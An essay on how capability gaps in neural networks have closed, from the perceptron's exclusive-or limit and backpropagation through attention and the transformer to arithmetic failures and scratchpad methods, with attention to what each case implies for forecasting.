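# How Capability Gaps in Neural Networks Have Closed: Small Changes or New Architectures, and How Much Warning to Expect

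## What counts as a small change, and what counts as a closed gap

A capability gap is a task that a class of neural networks has failed at in a documented test, while people or other programs succeed. In a well-known example, chatbots that could write working computer code gave the wrong number when users asked how many r's are in "strawberry". Researchers have documented many such gaps, and many have since closed. Some closed only after a new design replaced the old one, while others closed because someone reworded the question. The difference matters for judging how long a current weakness will last.

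### How the networks work

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, a formula measures how far the output is from the desired one, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. During inference, when someone uses the trained network, the weights stay fixed.

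A language model is a neural network trained mostly to predict the next piece of a text. This prediction phase, called pre-training, comes first and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, chosen for a particular skill or style of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones.

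Language models handle text in tokens, which are chunks of letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that an algorithm called byte-pair encoding picks the chunks by how often they occur. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits into "str", "raw" and "berry". The network receives a code for each chunk instead of the letters, which makes spelling questions harder than they look.

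Most leading models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked in tables Q, K and V, and d_k standing for the length of a key, the formula is

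Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. A pronoun can thus draw on a noun hundreds of words earlier in a single step, whereas the older recurrent networks had to carry the information through every word in between. But a weighted sum takes no account of order. The transformer therefore needs a position encoding, a signal that marks where each token stands. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token, partly in the hope that it would carry over to texts longer than those in training.

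The evidence for a gap usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with agreed answers and a rule for scoring.

### Five sizes of change

Sometimes developers close a gap through scale alone, by training the same kind of model with more computation, parameters (another name for weights) or data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear example from the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one solved example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same basic kind as GPT-3, with 540 billion parameters and about eight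 times the computation, and it scored above chance.

A change in use alters the prompt, the output format or the computation spent on answering, but not the model's weights. For example, a user might ask the model to write out intermediate steps before the answer (a chain of thought).

A component change alters one part of the model or the format of the data, or adds a short further training run. Toolformer's developers, for example, fine-tuned a model of 6.7 billion parameters to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that this took about 0.1 percent of the computation used in pre-training. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3 on mathematics benchmarks. The loose term "small tweaks" covers both component changes and changes in use.

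A new training stage adds a phase of learning, with its own objective, to an existing model. The recent example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, mostly in mathematics and code, whose answers a program can check. A new architecture goes further. It replaces the basic way the network processes information, so the old weights can't be reused and training starts from scratch, as happened in the move from recurrent networks to transformers.

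A small change can have a large effect, but the size of that effect is easy to misread. Davidson and colleagues measure it as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to perform as well without the enhancement as it does with it. The gain exceeds 20 for Toolformer on mathematics, and 5 for most of the enhancements they surveyed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use the same unit and seem to find the opposite, since most changes to single components in pre-training gave less than a factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data together made up 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023.

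The two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from single benchmarks, often the ones an enhancement was meant to improve, while Gundlach and colleagues measured general skill at predicting text. Both sets of numbers are imprecise, because the first comes from other people's published results and the second is extrapolated from models with under 30 million parameters. Still, a tweak can plausibly close one gap while hardly changing a model's overall ability, in which case tweaks will look more important in a history of gaps than in a history of efficiency.

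The borders between the five sizes are matters of judgement. For example, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, learned to follow instructions from human examples and ratings. Davidson and colleagues count it among the cheap enhancements, at about 0.3 percent of the cost of pre-training. *2025 LLM Year in Review*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), lists the same methods as two of the three main stages of building a language model. InstructGPT can therefore be classed as a component change because of its low cost, or as a training stage because it has a separate objective.

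Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the most disputed case. Karpathy calls it the "de facto new major stage" and puts it first in a list of "paradigm changes". Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists chain of thought and extra computation at answer time as landmarks alongside the transformer. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, writes that spending more computation on the answer "is not a new paradigm". The disagreement is partly about what the word "paradigm" means and partly about whether this stage of training adds abilities or brings out ones that pre-training had already produced.

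Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on a small open model and 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct answers from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. This recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just forcing the original model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses theory and experiments to argue the other side, that a model practising sub-tasks it can already solve during reinforcement learning builds chains of reasoning that the original model did not have.

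The substitution result makes the difference between the two models look small, but that does not mean the difference is easy to find. The borrowed tokens come from a model that has already gone through the training, and Zhang and colleagues did not reproduce the benefit when they used fixed rules to insert reflective words such as "Wait". A new training stage is best treated as a separate category, between a tweak and a new architecture in size.

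### Three reasons for a failure

A network may fail at a task because no setting of its weights would solve it, which theorists call a limit of expressivity. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes research showing that what a transformer can represent depends on its depth, width, numerical precision, position encoding and input length. How these results relate to the behaviour of real trained models is still largely open. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that certain recurrent networks can track a changing state in ways that transformers cannot, that transformers are better at recalling earlier items, and that a hybrid of the two can express tasks that neither can express alone. Some of these results rest on unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

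More training on the same network won't overcome a limit of this kind. Adding layers may help, since a task with many sequential steps may need about as many layers as steps, but the natural remedy is a different architecture. But the theorems usually concern the fixed amount of computation between an input and the next token. When the model writes intermediate steps, each added token brings another round of computation, so the model can solve a larger set of problems. Changing how a model is used can therefore get around a proven limit, and a forecaster who reads that "transformers cannot" do something needs to check what conditions the proof assumes.

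In other cases the network can represent a solution, but training does not find it. *Mind The Gap* (2025) calls this an expressivity-trainability gap. The best evidence for such a gap is a network that fails under one kind of training and succeeds under another. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case, a two-layer transformer trained to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, it got less than 1 percent right. The same network reached 100 percent when the training examples at first spelled out the intermediate results and then gradually dropped them. A twelve-layer network with ordinary fine-tuning also stayed below 1 percent, so greater size did not help here. Fixing a failure of training means changing the data or the objective, or adding a training stage, and the architecture can stay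 the same.

Finally, a model may have an ability that the test does not bring out. Philosophers and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a given occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) collect cases where the test was at fault. In one, people had outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. In another, models often showed a better grasp of grammar when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to a correct and an incorrect sentence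 than when researchers asked them which was better.

Changing how the model is used is enough to fix failures like these, and any user may already be able to make that change. Successes also call for caution, because *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single success does not establish a capacity.

The three reasons are hard to tell apart. GPT-3's developers pointed to its architecture and objective to explain failures that greater scale turned out to be enough to fix. Tokens are the standard explanation for miscounted letters, but in *CharBench* (2025) counting accuracy was more closely related to how many times a letter occurred than to how the tokenizer split the word. The multiplication result also has a competing explanation. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers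 in a line, and reports that 321 parameters are enough for a network that works step by step on a two-dimensional grid. Fixing a failure by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone gives much better evidence of its cause than the failure itself.

### Four dates for every gap

"Closed" can mean several things, so we distinguish four dates: when researchers documented the gap, when a fix first worked in research, when the fix reached the leading models, and when tests showed that it works on variations of the task as well as on the original examples. Lead time, the warning an observer gets, is the time from the first public sign of a fix to its arrival in the strongest deployed models.

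The strawberry question shows why the last date needs its own entry. By November 2025, two years after people began discussing it, leading chatbots answered it correctly when asked directly. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding an extra r to the word and a distracting parenthesis was enough to make Google's Gemini fail, and offers evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. These trials show that the gap had closed for one famous example but not yet for the skill. They were few and hand-picked, and the models are now a year old, so they don't settle how today's models perform. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem, data contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data and inflate the score.

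Scoring rules can shift the dates too. If only perfect answers count, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Wei and colleagues found that, on six tasks with such jumps, the probability the models gave to the right answer was already rising at model sizes where the benchmark score was still close to chance. They add that scoring is at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests.

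### Why the size of the remedy matters to a forecaster

A better prompt requires no training run. Anyone with access to the model can use it the day they read about it, so it can spread in weeks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. They conclude that a wide range of actors could extend the abilities of leading models, possibly in unanticipated ways. Some component changes are slower, because a part built into the network from the start may have to wait for the next full training run.

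A new training stage needs a developer with a strong base model and spare computing power, but it can move quickly once it brings gains. Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, recalls that during 2025 the new stage absorbed computation that laboratories had meant for pre-training. A new architecture requires pre-training from the beginning, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that time to scaling up and expects a successor to need less because the computing power now exists, which is a reasonable guess but still untested.

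Many small changes work only on models above a certain size. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues review, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. An observer who had tried the same prompt on a small model would have seen no benefit, and so would have had no warning that it would help a larger one.

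## Early gaps that took a new architecture: from single-layer networks to the transformer

Two older gaps were followed by a change of architecture, but neither had to wait for a new design to be invented. Single-layer networks could not compute a simple logical function. Researchers knew from the start of a design that could, but they had no way to train it. Recurrent translation models broke down on long sentences, and a smaller change fixed this before the transformer arrived.

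### Exclusive-or and the hidden layer

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, is a network that sorts inputs into two classes. In its single-layer form, the inputs connect directly to an output unit, which switches on if their weighted sum exceeds a threshold. A simple learning rule is guaranteed to find weights that classify every training example correctly, whenever such weights exist.

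In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks can and cannot compute. The best-known failure is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, the four possible inputs set four conditions:

- (0,0) must leave the unit off, so 0 ≤ θ.
- (1,0) must switch it on, so w₁ > θ.
- (0,1) must switch it on, so w₂ > θ.
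- (1,1) must leave it off, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. On a graph, the two "on" points sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line can separate them from the other two corners, so this is a limit of expressivity.

One hidden unit between the inputs and the output is enough to remove the limit. In an example from *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), the hidden unit receives both inputs with weight +1 and has a threshold of 1.5. The output unit receives both inputs with weight +1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

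| Inputs | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | 0 | off |
| 0, 1 | 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 1, 0 | 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off |

The hidden unit detects the one case that a straight line gets wrong and corrects the output. Rumelhart and colleagues add that the old network would also succeed if every input came with a third number, set to 1 when the first two are both 1. So changing the data format would also have closed this gap, but only for someone who already knew which feature was missing.

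Minsky and Papert already knew this, and had pointed out that a large enough hidden layer can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. Their harder theorems were about larger inputs. For example, a network of this kind can tell whether an odd number of inputs is on only if at least one hidden unit connects to every input, so designs whose units each connect to only a small patch of an image can't do it. But nobody in the field had a good way to find the hidden weights. The existing rule changes a weight in proportion to (t − o) · i, where t is the target output, o the actual output and i the input along that connection. A hidden unit has no target, because the training examples specify only what the final output should be.

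Rumelhart and colleagues supplied the missing rule, which became known as backpropagation. They first replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve f, because gradient descent needs a slope to follow. Each output unit then gets an error signal,

δ = (t − o) · f′(net)

where net is the unit's summed input and f′ the slope of the curve at that point. A hidden unit j gets its signal from the units k that it feeds, in proportion to the weights w that connect them:

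δⱼ = f′(netⱼ) · Σₖ δₖ wₖⱼ

The errors pass backwards through the network, layer by layer, and each weight changes in proportion to the error signal at the unit it feeds into. The backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward pass.

The main worry was that gradient descent would get stuck at a poor set of weights from which every small step increases the error. In hundreds of runs on exclusive-or, this happened twice. The method also learned to tell whether an odd or even number of inputs was on, for patterns of up to eight inputs, and in a four-input run the hidden units learned to count how many inputs were off. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), published in *Nature*, made the method famous and described its ability to create useful new features as what distinguished it from the perceptron rule.

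The mathematics was much older. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), control theorists understood the method in the 1960s, and machine learning researchers reinvented it several times. Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's earlier version only after making their own discovery. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces what was apparently the first explicit, efficient version to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, which did not mention neural networks. So by 1970, a year after *Perceptrons*, both halves of the solution were in print, but it took another fifteen years for someone to combine them and show convincingly that the result worked. I don't think this early sign gave much warning, since a forecaster would have had to look outside neural network research to find it.

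Minsky and Papert remained unconvinced, and in the 1988 expanded edition of their book they predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up.

### Long sentences and the origin of attention

The second case moved much faster. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state h, which it updates at each word x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

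The neural translation systems of 2014 used two networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder produced the translation from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, showed how this affected English-to-French translation. They used BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100. The neural model scored 13.9 on the full test set, against 33.3 for Moses, a conventional system that builds translations from stored phrases. Part of the gap came from the neural model's small vocabulary of 30,000 words. On sentences without unknown words, it scored 23.5 against 35.6 for Moses, and on those of 10 to 20 words the gap narrowed further, to 27.0 against 35.4. The neural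 model's scores fell as sentences got longer, while those of Moses tended to rise.

One long test sentence was about how a state could guarantee access to licensed marijuana while keeping cannabis businesses away from schools and playgrounds. The model's French translation was about balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection company. The model had trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, but that limit alone doesn't seem to explain its trouble with longer ones, because Cho and colleagues saw a similar trend after training on sentences of up to 50.

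They thought the most obvious explanation was that a fixed-length list lacks the capacity for a long, complicated sentence. But a second encoder with a very different design had the same weakness, so they also suspected the decoder, and they called for new architectures.

Two remedies appeared in the same month, September 2014. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) proposed changing how the model is used, by cutting a long sentence into short clauses that the model can translate with confidence and translating them one at a time. This improved the translation of long sentences but left the bottleneck in place.

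Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the bottleneck. Their encoder keeps one list of numbers, hⱼ, for every source word j. Before writing word i of the translation, the decoder compares its own current state with each hⱼ, using a small network that trains along with the rest. A softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ, and the decoder receives the weighted sum

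cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

For each word it produces, the decoder thus gets a new summary drawn mostly from the relevant part of the source. The transformer later adopted this attention mechanism. In the transformer's terms, the decoder's state is the query, and each hⱼ is both key and value.

Adding attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 with the same data and training procedure, and quality did not fall even on sentences of 50 words or more. A version with attention trained on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, which also beat the version without attention trained on sentences of up to 50. After longer training, the new model reached 36.2 on sentences without unknown words, slightly above Moses. On the full test set it still scored lower than Moses, 28.5 against 33.3, because attention did not address the vocabulary problem.

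The comparison is flawed because the new encoder also read the sentence in both directions and had twice as many units. Later work strengthens the case that attention was responsible. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) compared much deeper recurrent models with and without attention. Depth alone raised scores at nearly all sentence lengths but didn't close the gap, since the deep model without attention still got worse on long sentences. The one with attention held up beyond 70 words.

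Bahdanau and colleagues called their model a novel architecture. I class it as a component change because it added a single mechanism between two networks that still processed the text one word at a time. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, they wrote that attention had become an integral part of the leading translation models and that, in all but a few cases, it was used with a recurrent network.

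### Removing the recurrence

Attention had already fixed the recurrent network's trouble with long sentences, but Vaswani and colleagues still replaced the recurrent network, and the reason they put first was speed. Each hidden state depends on the one before, so a recurrent network needs n steps in sequence to read n words, however many processors are available. An attention layer handles all positions at once. It also links distant words directly, which helps because long paths between words make it harder to learn how they relate. The work in each attention layer grows with the square of n, but for the sentences of 2017 it was usually still less than in a recurrent layer, because n was usually smaller than the few hundred numbers that represented each word.

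Very few of the transformer's components were new. Researchers had already used self-attention, which is attention within a single text, for reading comprehension and summarization. The transformer's attention formula added a scaling factor to an existing one, and its shortcut connections between layers and normalization of layer outputs also came from earlier work. Other groups had already begun to remove recurrence. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) replaced the recurrent encoder with convolutional layers, each of which combines a few neighbouring words. Every output of such an encoder depends on a limited window of the sentence, but the experiments gave no clear evidence that translations were worse for sentences longer than the window.

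The last step was to drop recurrence and convolution and use attention throughout. This created a new problem, because attention takes a weighted average of its inputs, which blurs them. Vaswani and colleagues countered this by running eight smaller attention operations in parallel in each layer, so that each could pick out something different.

On English-to-German translation, the large transformer scored 28.4, compared with 24.6 for Google's recurrent system with attention, which used about the same amount of training computation. On English-to-French, the large transformer scored 41.8, higher than every earlier model, but the small one scored 38.1, lower than several of them.

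The transformer's parts arrived one by one over about three years, and someone following translation research would have seen models rely more on attention with each paper. But the last step still meant training new models from scratch, so whether this was one leap or a series of steps depends on what one is tracking. For the long-sentence gap, the decisive step was the component change of 2014. The new architecture mattered mainly because it reduced the compute needed for training, which is a different kind of contribution and has to be measured differently.

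### How much the transformer was worth

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure it by experiment. In the revised version of their study, they began with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and recorded how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss, the error in predicting the next token. Replacing the rotary position encoding with the original sine and cosine pattern multiplied the computation needed by 1.44. Using an older activation function, the formula that turns a unit's summed input into its output, multiplied it by 1.17. Moving the normalization step back to its older position had the largest effect, multiplying it by 1.87.

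Multiplying these factors together overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four older components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, but multiplying the separate estimates gives 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may perform worse than it did in the Model T. Swapping parts one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The improvements whose value stayed about the same at every scale together improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10.

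The move to the transformer behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters, and also LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the standard recurrent design before 2017) of up to 20.5 million. For each family they fitted a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training computation, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α says how quickly extra computation reduces the rest. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for one with 2017-style components, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

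A small difference in exponents matters a great deal because its effect grows with compute. If an LSTM trained with compute C reaches the same loss as a transformer trained with C/f, then f is the transformer's compute-equivalent gain. Setting the two curves equal shows that f grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one. Based on the fitted curves, it was about 77 at the amount of compute used for training in 2017.

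Extending the curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. Chinchilla scaling contributes another 3.7. It is named after a 2022 finding that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, whereas earlier guidance had put most of the extra computation into size. Everything else contributes 2.6, and the three factors multiply to roughly 3,360. The first two account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply. Of that 88 percent, only the transformer's part, 72 percent of the total, comes from a new architecture, since Chinchilla scaling changed how developers divided their computing budgets without changing the network.

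These figures are rough. The curves start at about 10¹⁶ operations, a millionth of the budget to which they extend. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, and the fit still matched the data at that starting point, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The study used a plain LSTM rather than later recurrent designs, and better tuning might have improved it, so the transformer's lead could be smaller than it looks. But all the training texts were only 128 tokens long, and transformers may gain more from longer ones. The two big changes' large share of the total is more reliable than the total itself, since they accounted for most of it throughout these tests.

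Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had given the transformer much less credit in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They fitted one formula to published results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, with loss depending on model size, data and year of publication. They estimated that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 were worth as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computation. The transformer accounted for a factor of 7.2 (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

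The two studies differ most at large budgets. At around 10²² operations, Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 6.6, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at 352. Much of this difference comes from Ho and colleagues' formula, which gives all architectures the same exponents and lets the transformer reduce the loss by a fixed percentage, estimated at 4.6%. Under that formula, the gain can hardly grow with scale. They also tried formulas with other kinds of exponents, including exponents that change over time. These fitted almost as well, so Ho and colleagues' data do not rule out the growth that Gundlach and colleagues found.

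Timing is also a problem, because transformers spread in the same years that budgets grew and many other methods improved. In a formula that includes the publication year, some of the transformer's effect may be counted as an effect of the year. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that changes in algorithms and scale are hard to separate in their data, and that experiments are better for measuring a single innovation. They also compared transformers with every other design in their collection, which is a harder test than comparing them with one plain LSTM.

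At the model sizes Gundlach and colleagues trained, the results don't conflict, since gains of 7.9 and 29 both lie inside the older study's interval. Ho and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Hernandez and Brown, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent model on English-to-French translation with 61 times less computation. I guess that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor in the tens at the compute budgets of its time. A factor in the hundreds is plausible at 2023 budgets, but that estimate comes from extrapolating a curve, and nobody is likely to train an old LSTM at that scale to check it.

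If gains do grow with scale, small experiments are a poor guide to which new designs will matter. At the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues studied, the transformer would have looked like a useful improvement of about eightfold, with little sign of how much larger the gain would be at scale. They point out that a future design could do worse than the transformer in small tests and overtake it in large ones, in which case the laboratories that can afford large tests would find out first.

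## Arithmetic: from failed multiplication to exact twenty-digit products

GPT-3 could write short news articles that people struggled to tell from human ones, but it could not reliably add two four-digit numbers. OpenAI reported both results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. The paper's ten arithmetic tests each had 2,000 random problems, with some solved examples in the prompt, and only exact answers counted. GPT-3 got all of the two-digit additions right, 80.2 percent of the three-digit additions, about a quarter of the four-digit and about a tenth of the five-digit. It got 29.2 percent of the two-digit multiplications right.

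Memorization doesn't explain the successes. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training text, and wrong answers often came from forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer. Scale had clearly helped, since the next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only half the time and scored below 10 percent on everything harder. A reader in 2020 could reasonably have expected more scale to fix the remaining errors.

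Three years later, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 still multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time, and that its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the factors grew towards five digits. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, of sizes such as three digits by three or four by two. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones. Training on written-out solutions gave the same pattern, as did training far past the point where scores had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for written-out solutions.

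Dziri and colleagues concluded that producing one word after another was "a fundamental challenge" that step-by-step solutions could not remove, and that progress would need fundamental innovations. They argued in part that errors compound. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a chain of n steps is right with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a chain of a hundred steps is right 37 percent of the time.

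### One product worked by hand

To see what is hard about multiplication, take 592 × 392. Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that a₀ = 2, a₁ = 9 and a₂ = 5 for the first factor, and b₀ = 2, b₁ = 9 and b₂ = 3 for the second. Each place k of the answer collects the products whose positions add up to k:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k

The answer digit is the last digit of the sum of sₖ and the carry from the previous place, and the remaining digits of that sum become the next carry.

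| Place | Products | Sum | Sum plus carry | Digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| units | 2·2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| tens | 2·9 + 9·2 | 36 | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| hundreds | 2·3 + 9·9 + 5·2 | 97 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| thousands | 9·3 + 5·9 | 72 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| ten thousands | 5·3 | 15 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| hundred thousands | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The answer is 232,064. The first and last digits are easy to find, since rounding to 600 × 400 gives the leading 2, and 2 × 2 gives the final 4. The hundreds digit is harder because it depends on all six input digits, through three products added in its own column and a carry from the lower columns. A small error in that carry changes the answer. If it were 2 instead of 3, the column would total 99 instead of 100, so the hundreds digit would be 9 instead of 0, and the thousands digit would change too.

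Dziri and colleagues calculated that someone could guess the first and last digits of a product without doing the full multiplication, and confirmed that models learned those shortcuts. Models can still get the easy last digit wrong, though. On this same problem, two of Meta's Llama 2 models confidently wrote the correct leading 2 but got the final 4 in only about 20 percent of samples, according to *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024).

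A model that answers immediately must also write the leading digit first, even though that digit can depend on every carry in the table. Writing out the table removes this difficulty, because each entry depends on only a few digits and the carry just above it. Writing the answer backwards helps less. It makes each carry available when the model needs it, but the middle column still contains as many products as each factor has digits.

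### Writing out the steps

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed failures at arithmetic to how people were using the transformer. A model that has to answer immediately spends the same computation on a hard sum as on an easy one. They kept the architecture but trained the model to write out its working before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model restates the problem with a carry of 0, writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally writes 86.

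They called this working space a scratchpad. Besides allowing extra computation, it keeps intermediate results in the text, where the model can attend to them later. The model also has to write each intermediate result as a definite digit, which stops small inaccuracies from building up inside the network.

"Show Your Work: Scratchpads for Intermediate Computation with Language Models" fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved such sums, while models without one failed at every size. On sums of nine and ten digits, which no model had practised, models with a scratchpad improved steadily with size, and those without one failed completely. A scratchpad also helped without fine-tuning, raising a 137-billion-parameter model's score on evaluating polynomials from 8.8 to 20.1 percent when the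 prompt contained four examples.

A month later, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) relied on the prompt alone and wrote the steps in ordinary language. With eight worked examples in the prompt, PaLM achieved the best result at the time on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, beating a fine-tuned GPT-3 that used a separate program to check its answers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain of thought without any examples.

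Multiplication took longer to solve. When Dziri and colleagues put worked long multiplications into the prompt, accuracy rose, but the benefit disappeared as the numbers grew. One possible reason is that the steps were still too big or too many for the models of the time. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows how a single oversized step can ruin a calculation. A six-layer model with 10.6 million parameters learned to split 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3). It handled the single-digit products and the zeros correctly but gave the total as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The model could add two numbers almost perfectly, but the format required it to sum as many as nine in one step, and it scored zero on multi-digit multiplication.

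### Digit order and digit tokens

Other researchers changed how the numbers are written. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reversed the answers to addition problems so that the units digit came first. Each digit of the answer then depends only on two input digits and a carry. Accuracy rose sharply, and the models needed far less training data. This is a component change that takes very little effort to make.

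*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) casts some doubt on the natural explanation that reversal helps by letting the network learn addition from right to left, as a child does. Small transformers that learned to add four numbers mastered the highest digits first and the lowest last, even when they wrote the answer in reverse. Reversal may still make the task easier, but apparently for some other reason.

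The order in which a model fills in digits also matters after training. Masked diffusion models are language models that can fill in the blanks of a text in any order. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) tested them on additions with long chains of carries, using a simple formula fitted to the network's internal state to pick a digit whose incoming carry the model could already work out. With the weights unchanged, one model went from 141 correct answers out of 180 to all 180, and another from 165 to 179, but two others got worse.

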